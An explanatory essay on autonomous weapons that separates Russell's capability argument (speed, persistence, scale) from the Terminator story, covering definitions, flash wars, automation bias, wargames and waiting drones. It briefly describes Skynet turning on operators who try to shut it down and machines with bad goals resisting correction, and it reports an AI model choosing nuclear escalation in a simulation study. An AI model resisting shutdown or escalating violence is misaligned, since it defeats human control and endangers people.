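# Autonomous weapons and the Terminator comparison: speed, persistence, accuracy and scale as sources of danger

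## What autonomous weapons are and how the argument departs from the Terminator story

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some weapons that arguably fit this description are more than thirty years old. Governments have discussed limits on them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty against arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Both sides in the war in Ukraine are now testing versions that use artificial intelligence to recognise targets.

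People discussing autonomous weapons tend to bring up the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer turns on the human race. Many researchers who want limits on these weapons think the comparison is misleading. Their capability argument is that the weapons are dangerous even without hostile aims of their own, because they can act fast, operate for long periods, and hit targets accurately under human orders, and are cheap enough to buy in large numbers. Machine-goal risk is the separate worry that an AI system might pursue aims its makers did not intend and resist correction. To judge how much the capability argument proves, and whether it gives anyone a reason to stop worrying about machine goals, we first need to know which weapons it is about.

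### Who chooses the target

The word "drone" covers machines that leave very different decisions to people. The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, for example, is remotely piloted. A crew on the ground flies it over a satellite link, watches through its cameras and decides what to fire at and when. The capability argument is not about drones like the Reaper, because people choose their targets.

A drone with terminal guidance gives software a little more control, letting it steer the weapon over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. The American Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target when the data link failed,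 though operators mostly flew them until the final dive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* likewise treats a weapon as autonomous only if it chooses its target independently, so a munition that waits for a good moment to hit a target designated by a person does not qualify.

Supervised weapons attack by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. The standard example is the Phalanx gun on American warships, which has only seconds to detect and shoot down an incoming missile. Experts disagree about whether supervised weapons count as autonomous. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes them. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a founder of the campaign against autonomous weapons, excludes them. He argues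 in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that guns like the Phalanx are local and defensive, do not target humans, and work only when people switch them on in an emergency. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive drew a similar line in its rules, allowing supervised weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, but not to select people as targets.

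Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, selects its own target. It flies over an area searching for radar signals, classifies each as friendly or hostile, and dives on a hostile one. Whoever launches it knows the area and the kind of target, but not which radar it will hit. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and Sharkey puts it on the cusp of autonomy. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out more generally that the usual definition includes mundane systems that have existed for decades, so autonomy in this sense long predates modern AI.

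AI lets autonomous weapons recognise many more kinds of object. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza (2026), summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reported that Ukrainian experts believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. On the approach, they believe, the drone picked the exact object to strike, such as a propane tank, from the kinds of object its makers had trained it to recognise. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence comes from one side of a war, and the *Times* photographed two similar drones but did not show the wreckage of the one used in the strike. Still, investigators had physical remains and readable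 code, and both indicated that the weapon had no link to an operator.

Diplomats negotiating under the CCW have come close to settling whether the Zaporizhzhia drone counts as an autonomous weapon, given that a person chose the petrol station. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of their Group of Governmental Experts, describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", and adds that a weapon still counts when a person has set the parameters of the target. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026) lists further drafts and a final report from 2026. During that year's talks, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition also covers a weapon when people give it a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. On that reading the drone qualifies,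 if the Ukrainian account is right. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

No definition can classify every weapon by its hardware alone. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. The company markets it with a supervising operator, and its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The same drone could therefore fall into any of three categories, depending on how its owners use it. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* finds that many existing weapons also fit different official definitions in different modes. The best-known dispute concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that hunted retreating fighters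 in Libya in 2020, according to a UN report. Some analysts call that the use of a fully autonomous weapon, but the manufacturer rejects the label and says a human operator performs the drone's strikes.

The owners of autonomous weapons are not always required to keep a person in the decision. Michael Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy has no "human in the loop" requirement, though officials and commentators often say it does.

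Military "decision support" software also falls outside the category of autonomous weapons. Muir (2026), in *Forget the Terminator*, distinguishes AI inside a weapon from this software, which sifts intelligence and proposes whom or what to strike while a person decides whether to act. The software may greatly speed up killing, but the weapon used need not choose anything.

### What a chess program shows

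A weapon can choose its target without understanding what it is doing or wanting anything. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence came close to assuming otherwise in its policy, describing autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* observes that this standard seems to require a degree of self-awareness. No system in use then or now clearly meets it, so a government that adopts it can discuss autonomous weapons for years as a future technology.

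Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a plainer account in the essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022). Russell writes that the autonomy that matters in a weapon involves "no mystery, no evil intent, no self-awareness" and that, to an AI researcher, it is exactly the kind people give a chess program. Programmers write the program but do not choose its moves. Somebody presses the start button, the game soon reaches a position nobody has ever seen, and the program calculates where to move and which enemy pieces to take. An autonomous weapon calculates in the same way, using camera images that the operator did not have when the weapon set off.

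The comparison is useful because it distinguishes two kinds of choice that the word "autonomous" can cover. The programmers chose the program's aim, which is to win the game, and the program chooses the moves. At Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian account, people chose to attack a petrol station and software chose which part of it to hit. A machine can therefore make lethal choices about how to achieve an aim even when only people choose the aim.

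Chess is a less useful guide to how well a machine will choose targets. A chess program always has a record of which pieces belong to the opponent, while a weapon's software has to identify the enemy from an image of a street, where no rules limit what may appear.

### The films

The story people have in mind comes from James Cameron's films *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991). In them, the United States gives control of its strategic weapons to Skynet, a defence computer network. Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware, and its frightened operators try to switch it off. It responds by firing nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home, and its machines then hunt down the survivors. The Terminator is one of these machines, a robot in human skin that Skynet sends back in time to kill Sarah Connor, whose son will lead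 the human resistance. It feels no pity or fatigue, and nobody can talk it out of its mission. It knows little more than her name and city, so it starts killing the Sarah Connors listed in the Los Angeles phone book.

The story contains two dangers. Skynet acquires an aim that its makers never gave it, while the Terminator tirelessly carries out an order with a crude way of identifying its target. In the second film, the resistance captures a Terminator of the same model, reprograms it and sends it back to protect Connor's son, and it is just as relentless. The capability argument concerns relentless machines like the Terminator and leaves out Skynet. It also adds the danger of very large numbers of machines, whereas the films' main plots follow one or two machines pursuing one or two people.

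### From Geneva to *Slaughterbots*

Russell became involved in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed to ask for support for a campaign against "killer robots". The campaigners worried about mistakes, such as a robot attacking children because they are playing with toy guns. Russell first suggested a professional code that would forbid computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill humans. Two years later the CCW's members invited Russell to Geneva to explain autonomy, judge whether the weapons were feasible, and weigh the reasons for and against them.

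Expert estimates of when autonomous weapons would be feasible varied widely. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates had said that such weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", and the British Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" for certain uses. Eleven years on, the estimate of 20 to 30 years looks badly wrong. The 18-month estimate is harder to judge, because a drone that picks out a tank at a petrol station is still some way from the weapons that Russell went on to describe.

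Russell came to regard the campaign's stress on mistakes as a strategic error. The American and British delegations gave the obvious reply that better software will make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, so autonomous weapons will protect civilians. Russell noticed that they were tacitly assuming armies would use autonomous weapons much as they already use remotely piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and against different people, civilian deaths could rise even as each weapon becomes more precise. Moral objections seemed unlikely to persuade governments that distrusted one another's morals, so Russell appealed to their self-interest instead.

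The argument was that AI removes the human from the weapon, so a lethal machine can be far smaller, cheaper and more agile than a tank or a soldier with a gun. Because no weapon needs its own supervisor, whoever owns a very large number can send them all at once. Russell called the mass production of such machines speculative, but believed it would end in cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction that no government should want its enemies to have. The argument delighted the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not the Americans and the British, whom Russell suspected of hoping to keep a military lead.

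In July 2015 Russell and other researchers published an open letter calling for a ban. By Russell's count, 4,667 AI researchers signed it, including almost the entire leadership of the field, along with nearly 27,000 other people. The letter received press coverage around the world, but the comparison to Skynet persisted. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell recalled a meeting with a very senior official of the US Defense Department. The official said "with a straight face" that, according to the department's experts, there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell did not dispute this, but the researchers had come to discuss something else, and he thought that if someone in that position had misunderstood them, probably everybody had.

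That meeting helped persuade Russell to make a film. He wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a script, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, paid for the film. *Slaughterbots* runs for just under eight minutes. In one strand, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny flying weapon that recognises faces. In the other, unknown attackers use such weapons against targets including members of the US Congress and university students. The harm comes from the people who use the weapons, which work as advertised and never rebel. The title was meant to be more precise than "drones", the word the team had kept using, which properly means remotely piloted aircraft. That usage annoyed American officials, who did not want their own aircraft drawn into the treaty talks.

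*Slaughterbots* premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. All the drones in it were computer-generated, but many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Stills from the film gradually began to replace pictures of Terminators in news stories. Other writers now open by rejecting the Terminator comparison. In a 2020 article, Sharkey wrote that autonomous weapons are not humanoid robots "conspiring to take over", and in October 2026 Muir told readers to forget the Terminator.

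### The argument in premises

Russell makes the case in essays and interviews, but it comes apart easily into three premises and a conclusion.

1. People choose the aims. A government, an army or an armed group decides whom to attack, describes the target to the weapons and launches them.
2. Removing the operator lifts limits on speed, endurance and number. Software can react faster than a person, it does not tire, and one person can launch many weapons without a pilot for each.
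3. Cheap parts make large numbers affordable.
4. So a few people can kill many.

The argument departs from the films in its first premise. It depends mostly on the second, which has a limit that Russell readily admits. He told Crowder that an attacker using a few dozen weapons may as well use human pilots, who for now would do better, and that autonomy becomes necessary only at the scale of tens of thousands. He compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because software can repeat a task as often as there are machines to run it.

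The third premise explains why Russell, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, says in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* that he is not "too worried" about swarms of robotic battle tanks. A modern tank costs around nine million dollars, and there are much cheaper ways to flatten a city. Russell fears autonomy in cheap weapons rather than autonomy alone.

The conclusion also requires that enough of the weapons find the right targets and that defenders fail to stop most of them. Neither is a safe assumption. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military technology, replied in the same article that small drones are vulnerable in several ways and that the incentive to invest in countermeasures grows with the threat.

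Autonomous weapons can also produce a result that nobody chose, even when people set their aims. Sharkey imagines a border in 2040 where a sensor fault makes one autonomous tank fire, the other side's machines respond, and a war is under way before commanders understand what started it. This would be a flash war, in which automated systems start or enlarge the fighting by reacting to each other before people can intervene. No machine in Sharkey's scenario has a hostile aim either, so it belongs with the capability argument, although the harm is accidental rather than intended, as it is in Russell's scenario.

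The argument describes a route to mass killing in which every machine carries out its orders. If its premises hold and the weapons get through, catastrophe does not require rogue machine goals. People also make the similar-sounding claim that rogue machine goals pose no danger. No number of such routes could establish that, because showing that one danger is real does not rule out another.

A headline can easily slip from saying that autonomous weapons are dangerous even if they never rebel to saying that rebellion is not a danger. Breaking Defense tells its readers not to fear robots that rebel, and adds, "Fear robots that obey the wrong human." The sentence about obedience summarizes the capability argument, but nothing in the article supports dismissing rebellion. The official who reassured Russell made the opposite mistake, concluding that there was no problem because there was no Skynet.

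Russell writes in the essay that a "conscious, malicious Skynet" has never been a real problem, but this rules out only the danger from machines that are conscious and malicious. A machine with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous without being either, just as a chess program plays to win without any feelings about its opponent. Russell takes the danger of badly chosen goals seriously and wrote a book about it, *Human Compatible* (2019).

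## Speed: attacks and replies faster than people can judge

The second premise of the capability argument starts with speed, meaning that software can react faster than a person. Automation shortens the thinking before an attack but does not make a drone or missile fly faster, so its effect depends on how much of the available time the thinking used to take.

A typical attack has five steps: detecting an object, identifying it, deciding whether to attack, assigning a weapon, and getting the weapon to the target. Software can cut the middle three from minutes to fractions of a second. A weapon that needs no radio link also avoids the delay of sending pictures to an operator and commands back. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, call this a clear tactical advantage over a remotely controlled opponent. Software speeds up the first and last steps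 much less, because sensors have a limited range and a long-range ballistic missile still needs 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

Armies can speed up the middle steps without using autonomous weapons. According to the website Vision of Humanity, American forces in the 2026 war with Iran used a system meant to cut the time for targeting decisions from days to seconds, and struck 1,000 targets on the first day. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, so this average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target.

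### The time budget

Defenders have less freedom than attackers to take their time. Suppose a radar detects an object 1 kilometre from a base, flying towards it at 40 metres a second (144 kilometres an hour). The object will arrive in 25 seconds. In that time, one operator could look at the screen, ask whether a friendly aircraft is due and decide whether to fire. If ten objects arrive together, the operator has 2.5 seconds for each, or 2 seconds if an interceptor needs 5 of those 25 seconds to reach its target.

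More generally, the time available for each object is the detection distance divided by the objects' speed, multiplied by the number of operators and divided by the number of objects. Detecting the ten objects at 2 kilometres, or adding a second operator at the original 1 kilometre, would allow 5 seconds for each. An operator who needs 5 seconds per decision can handle only five of the ten at 1 kilometre, however many interceptors the base owns. Sending more weapons at once than a defence can deal with is called saturation, and in this case the operator is overloaded before any other part of the defence.

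Ten drones on fixed routes use up a defending operator's time just as quickly as ten that choose their own targets. Much of the pressure to automate defence therefore comes from the number of attacking weapons and the short distances involved, and it would remain even if only one side had autonomous weapons.

Navies faced this problem decades ago. Horowitz (2016) explains in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that an operator normally picks the targets for guns like the Phalanx, but can switch the guns to automatic when there are too many targets to handle. Ukraine now faces a similar problem when defending its cities. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. It argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more civilian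 and military deaths.

### What supervision is worth

An operator who supervises the software has no more time to check each object than one who must approve each attack. If the software attacks one object every 2.5 seconds, a supervisor who wants to check every choice has 2.5 seconds for each. When that time runs out, a supervised defence fires at the unchecked object, while a defence that needs approval does not.

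Whether this trade is sensible depends on what else is in the sky. A mistaken shot over empty sea may waste only ammunition, but near an airport or a friendly air base it may kill everyone on an aircraft. A supervisor there can still help, for example by keeping the system off until an attack begins or stopping it on news of an approaching friendly aircraft, but catching one wrong choice in a rapid series is much harder.

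People also tend to trust the computer, which researchers call automation bias. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites studies of high-pressure work in which operators accepted machine suggestions without real scrutiny. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, predicts that supervision will "collapse" into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. The best-known accidents only partly support this, because not all of them involve too much trust in a machine.

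On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Members of the ship's crew took it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. US Navy investigators found from recordings that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. They concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

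The physicist Mark Gubrud traces his support for a ban on autonomous weapons to this case. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, he accepts that human error seems to have been decisive, but he also blames heavy reliance on complex automated systems under time pressure. A supporter of automation could reply that people got the altitude wrong even though the computer had it right.

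During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no identification signal to correct the error. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

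The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach might have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended that operators be more involved. Horowitz notes that nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction.

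People were already involved in both decisions to fire, so requiring human involvement would not have prevented either accident. The *Vincennes* crew misread correct data, and the Patriot crew believed a wrong classification. More time might have helped both crews, because a few more readings would have made it clearer that the airliner was climbing and that the Tornado was not a missile. Lack of time therefore explains the danger better than automation alone.

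### How a flash war could start

In those accidents the target did not shoot back. If both sides had automated weapons, a mistake could set off a flash war like the one Sharkey imagines. Suppose countries A and B both keep autonomous drones along a disputed border. Each has programmed its drones to respond to an attack immediately, because drones that wait may not survive the first shots.

1. Sunlight glints off something on B's side, and A's software classifies the flash as a launch.
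2. A's drones scatter, and some fly towards the border to intercept.
3. B's software detects a sudden advance, classifies it as an attack and fires.
4. A's software detects the fire and returns it.

By the fourth step both sides really are under attack, so a commander looking at the screen for the first time will see a correct report of enemy fire rather than a false alarm. Altmann and Sauer say that glints, unexpected movements or simple malfunctions could trigger such an exchange. They add that neither side could test it beforehand, since it depends on how the other side's weapons behave.

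Speed determines whether anyone has time to step in, but not whether the fighting grows. That depends on how large each reply is compared with the attack before it. Suppose each reply takes two seconds and is one and a half times as large as the attack before it. After ten replies, or 20 seconds, the latest attack is about 58 times as large as the first. If each reply is only four-fifths as large, the tenth is about a tenth the size of the first attack, and the fighting dies away.

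*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence (2025)* describes an extreme version of the growing case, in which states set tens of millions of drones to retaliate automatically whenever a rival crosses a red line. The drones counterattack too heavily, each response crosses another red line, and the resulting war kills almost everyone. The scenario illustrates how things could go wrong and includes no estimate of how likely that is. It requires far more automation than a border force. In the simpler example, the fighting would die down once the drones within range had destroyed each other, and leaders would have to decide whether to send more.

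They might make that decision badly, with losses mounting and each side convinced that the other fired first. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warns that if combat outpaces human control, leaders may struggle to manage escalation or end a war.

### The stock-market comparison

Automated systems have already escalated in response to each other in commerce. Altmann and Sauer describe how two sellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out from the daily prices that one program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, while the other set its price very slightly below the first's. Each round took about a day and raised both prices by about 27 per cent. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually noticed.

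The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was much faster. A large automated sell order reached an American market that was already volatile, high-frequency trading programs traded the same contracts back and forth, and prices collapsed within minutes. Some shares briefly sold for a cent. A safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange then paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, and prices then steadied and recovered. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

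Markets could recover this way because one exchange can halt every trader's program at once, whether or not the traders agree. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority can do this to two hostile states. Leaders can talk over a hotline, but each would have to stop their own weapons and trust the other to do the same, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

In another respect, the comparison makes war look more likely than it is. Trading programs buy and sell all day, which gives them many chances to go wrong, while weapons at a border spend nearly all their time not firing. The flash crash shows that automated systems can interact faster than people can understand. It isn't evidence of how often weapons would do so, and no known war has begun this way.

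### Speed and the fear of losing

Strategic stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first. Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons would weaken it by removing the time to check whether an attack is real. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, caused by things like sunlight on clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. People had minutes or hours to check, and they held back. If two forces of autonomous weapons were close together, people might have only a fraction of a second.

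Their second reason is that whichever side attacked first might gain a great deal, because large groups of small weapons could strike from many directions and would be hard to stop. This danger does not depend on an accident. If such weapons appeared to threaten nuclear forces or their communications, nuclear-armed rivals would grow more nervous even if an attack had little chance of working. Altmann and Sauer accept that these pressures would not arise against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

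Horowitz's article *When Speed Kills* (2019) also covers this subject. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, it draws on older deterrence research and examples from military history. He is most concerned about how speed affects leaders' expectations. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his view that fighting at machine speed can bring faster victory but also faster defeat. A government that expects to lose within hours may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on the first warning, or authorise local commanders in advance to use them. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the fear of speed can create this pressure whatever the weapons can actually do.

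The same article gives reasons to expect less trouble. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have reason to refuse automation they cannot trust. Faster software may also give people more time. If a missile will arrive in ten minutes and analysts need four to confirm the launch, the leader has six minutes to think. If software can confirm it in one minute, the leader has nine. Horowitz expects the most dangerous uses of AI in states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, but says there is too little evidence to settle the question.

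Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more pessimistic about where politics is heading. In their October article, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they argue that competition between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and reduce the time for decisions in a crisis. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. Their argument extends the earlier reasoning but adds no new test of it.

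### What the wargames found

No flash war has happened yet, so researchers use wargames to study how one might start. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the most relevant one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its scenario put a dominant China against the United States, Japan and South Korea, all with AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the study, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause a conflict to escalate just as fast.

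The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, describes the game move by move. Japan and the United States held exercises near disputed islands with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of the blockade, and it failed. China turned to submarine warfare, sinking an uncrewed cargo ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed submarine in response, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

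RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be poor at reading the signals people use to calm a crisis. The riskiest combination, found on the Chinese side, was machines making decisions while people were in the line of fire. The allies had a safer arrangement, in which people made the decisions and mostly machines were at risk, but they kept having to respond to China's moves.

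The sequence of moves supports the point about signals better than the point about speed. The strange blockade confused people because they could not tell what it meant, and a slower one would have confused them just as much. The deadliest turn came when the American and Japanese side decided to sink a crewed submarine. Wong says that the first deaths made it "a different game".

Research by Erik Lin-Greenberg is consistent with that. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, he found that losing a drone tends to draw milder retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. The Forge also cites a more recent report from CNA, an American research organisation, which predicts that automated systems will cause escalation, though its argument is largely conceptual. Both could be right, since machines may lower the stakes of a clash while they fight only one another, but not once people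 die.

RAND called its study exploratory, and one game with one group of players cannot show how often anything would happen. According to a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks, wargames commonly have few runs and uncontrolled variables, and they push players towards action more than real life does.

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models from three companies played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, some with a deadline and some without. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. It reached all-out nuclear war in two of those games, although the simulation's rule for accidents caused the final escalation both times. Claude never went beyond nuclear threats, and the highest level of threat it reached was the same with or without a deadline.

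Time pressure therefore affected one model's choices much more than another's. Newer models have since replaced these, and the deadline limited how long a crisis could last rather than forcing replies within seconds. According to a critique in War on the Rocks, the work is thoughtful but reveals little about conflicts that people control. The work is more relevant to whether governments should take a model's advice in a crisis than to how two groups of drones would behave.

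### Thresholds, delays and deterrence

Commanders can reject the rules that make a flash war possible. The 25-second limit applies only to stopping an object that is about to hit, so they can take longer to decide whether to retaliate against whoever sent it. A base could let its guns shoot down incoming drones automatically but require an officer's order for any strike across the border. If A's drones in the earlier example had defended A's side without flying forward, B's software would have had no advance to detect.

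One cautious side may be enough to stop the fighting from growing. Suppose B replies with one and a half times the force it receives, while A replies with half. Each round then multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the exchange shrinks. The textbook's price rose because one program added 27 per cent while the other took off almost nothing. A delay also helps, by giving people a pause like the one the Chicago exchange gave its traders.

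But A may lose the drones that hold back, and its commanders will know this when they choose the settings. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as electronic warfare. Altmann and Sauer quote him as also admitting that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Scharre has proposed that states agree on "rules of the road" and keep people in the network as fail-safes. Gubrud replies that this would be very hard for people whose screens show an attack under way, and that the weapons may be fighting before anyone has sorted out a false alarm.

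Fast defences may also prevent some wars, because governments have less reason to launch attacks they expect to fail. But a fast attacking force rewards whoever uses it first, whereas a gun that can only shoot down incoming missiles gives its owner little reason to strike first. Another RAND study, on technology and deterrence, found that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, and that the greater risk came from several technologies together worsening familiar problems.

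## Persistence: weapons that wait, search and keep working without a radio link

Calling a drone "persistent" can mean that it stays in an area for a long time, never gets tired or frightened, or carries on after losing contact with its operators. A weapon may have only one of these qualities. The Reaper can circle for many hours while crews on the ground work in shifts, but it depends on its satellite link. A small drone with the right software might finish an attack without any link, but its battery may last only half an hour.

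Like the Terminator, real autonomous weapons don't get tired. A sentry who has watched an empty road for six hours may miss a truck when it appears, while software applies the same checks to every image. Flying a small attack drone by hand is also physically and mentally demanding, according to *Waiting Drones*, an article by the drone manufacturer RSI Europe. But software may also repeat a mistake, such as identifying a tractor as an armoured vehicle every time it passes.

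Freedom from fear comes more from distance than from autonomy, since a Reaper's crew is in no danger from the people below either. It can also make restraint easier. A frightened soldier may shoot at somebody reaching into a coat. An army can risk losing a drone, so the people who program it can make it wait until the object is visible, though they may choose not to.

### Keeping a drone overhead

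Suppose a drone can fly for 30 minutes, spends 10 of them travelling to an area and back, and then needs 60 minutes on the ground before it can fly again. It is over the area for 20 minutes in every 90, so keeping one drone there at all times requires five (90 ÷ 20 = 4.5, rounded up). If one crashes, the remaining four can cover only 80 minutes in every 90.

The number of drones needed depends heavily on these assumptions. If the area is further away and the round trip takes 20 minutes, each drone has only 10 minutes overhead and the owner needs nine drones. If a ground crew can get each drone flying again in 10 minutes instead of 60, two are enough for the original area. Continuous coverage does not require autonomy, because pilots could take turns flying the same drones. Autonomous software reduces the number of pilots needed but does not extend battery life.

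Constant cover in the original example takes 72 flights a day. If one flight in fifty ends in a crash or a serious breakdown, the owner loses about ten drones a week, twice the size of the original fleet. People also have to charge, inspect and repair the drones around the clock, and they get tired.

Bad weather can ground a whole fleet of drones at once. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) quotes a senior Ukrainian officer who said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into Pokrovsk in rain or fog, when Ukraine had trouble flying drones, compared with no more than 10 in good weather. The institute did not think weather decided the battle, but an army that relies on drones to watch its front line is easier to infiltrate in fog.

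### Weapons that wait

A loitering munition has to keep flying while it waits. The Harpy, which searches for radars, can stay over an area for up to nine hours, according to a Verge article cited in Rešlová's case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Russell put the figure at six hours in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). Three or four Harpies launched one after another could therefore cover an area for a full day.

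Boats can wait much longer because they float without using their engines. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit used Magura sea drones to ambush and sink the Russian missile boat *Ivanovets* in a Crimean lake, as the unit's commander recalled in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025). A later model, the V7, carries anti-aircraft missiles and can stay at sea for days. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, human pilots used it to shoot down two Russian warplanes in May 2025. Ukraine unveiled the V11 in August 2026. It carries smaller drones and can stay at sea for up to seven days, according to the manufacturer's figure reported in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s fleet is set to get 150 uncrewed vessels in 2026*.

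The Russian and Ukrainian armies now both use small drones that fly to a roadside, land and wait for a vehicle. Ukrainian soldiers call them *zhduns*, or "those who wait", according to Militarnyi's *Ambush Revealed*. A drone on the ground needs very little power. RSI Europe's product analyst says one could in theory wait for up to a week, but that operators usually need four to eight hours. The tactic helped drive Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region, according to Trench Art's *Russia's Best Drones Lie in Wait Beside the Road*.

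These drones wait by themselves, but people still choose whom they attack. In a Ukrainian video described in Charter 97's *The AFU Showed How They Trapped The Russian Military In A Trap*, a second drone spots moving Russian vehicles, and the waiting drone takes off. RSI Europe's analyst expects future versions to recognise types of vehicle and tell military equipment from civilian objects. If such a drone attacked without waiting for an operator, it would be an autonomous weapon.

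Persistent drones can do a lot of harm before that happens. The Institute for the Study of War found that Russian strikes on vehicles around Pokrovsk forced Ukrainian soldiers to walk 10 to 15 kilometres to the front. Officials restricted civilian travel on a highway that was 40 to 50 kilometres behind the front in places. Russian operators used waiting drones against both civilian and military vehicles, so having a person at the controls did not guarantee that civilians were protected.

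### Why jamming encourages autonomy

Most small attack drones receive commands and send back video by radio, as the Kyiv Independent explains. Jammers drown out those signals, often just as the drone nears the people it was sent to attack. If software took over at that point, its task would depend on how far the attack had got.

If the link fails after the pilot has picked a target, terminal guidance may be enough to finish the attack. If the target is a building, the drone can fly to its known position. Moving targets are harder to attack without a link. Suppose the link fails when the drone is 600 metres from a road and the pilot has not yet picked out a vehicle. At 20 metres a second, the drone takes 30 seconds to reach the road, and in that time a truck travelling at 15 metres a second moves 450 metres. The drone can abandon the attack or search for a target by itself, so an owner who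 wants to attack vehicles on that road has a reason to let software choose the target.

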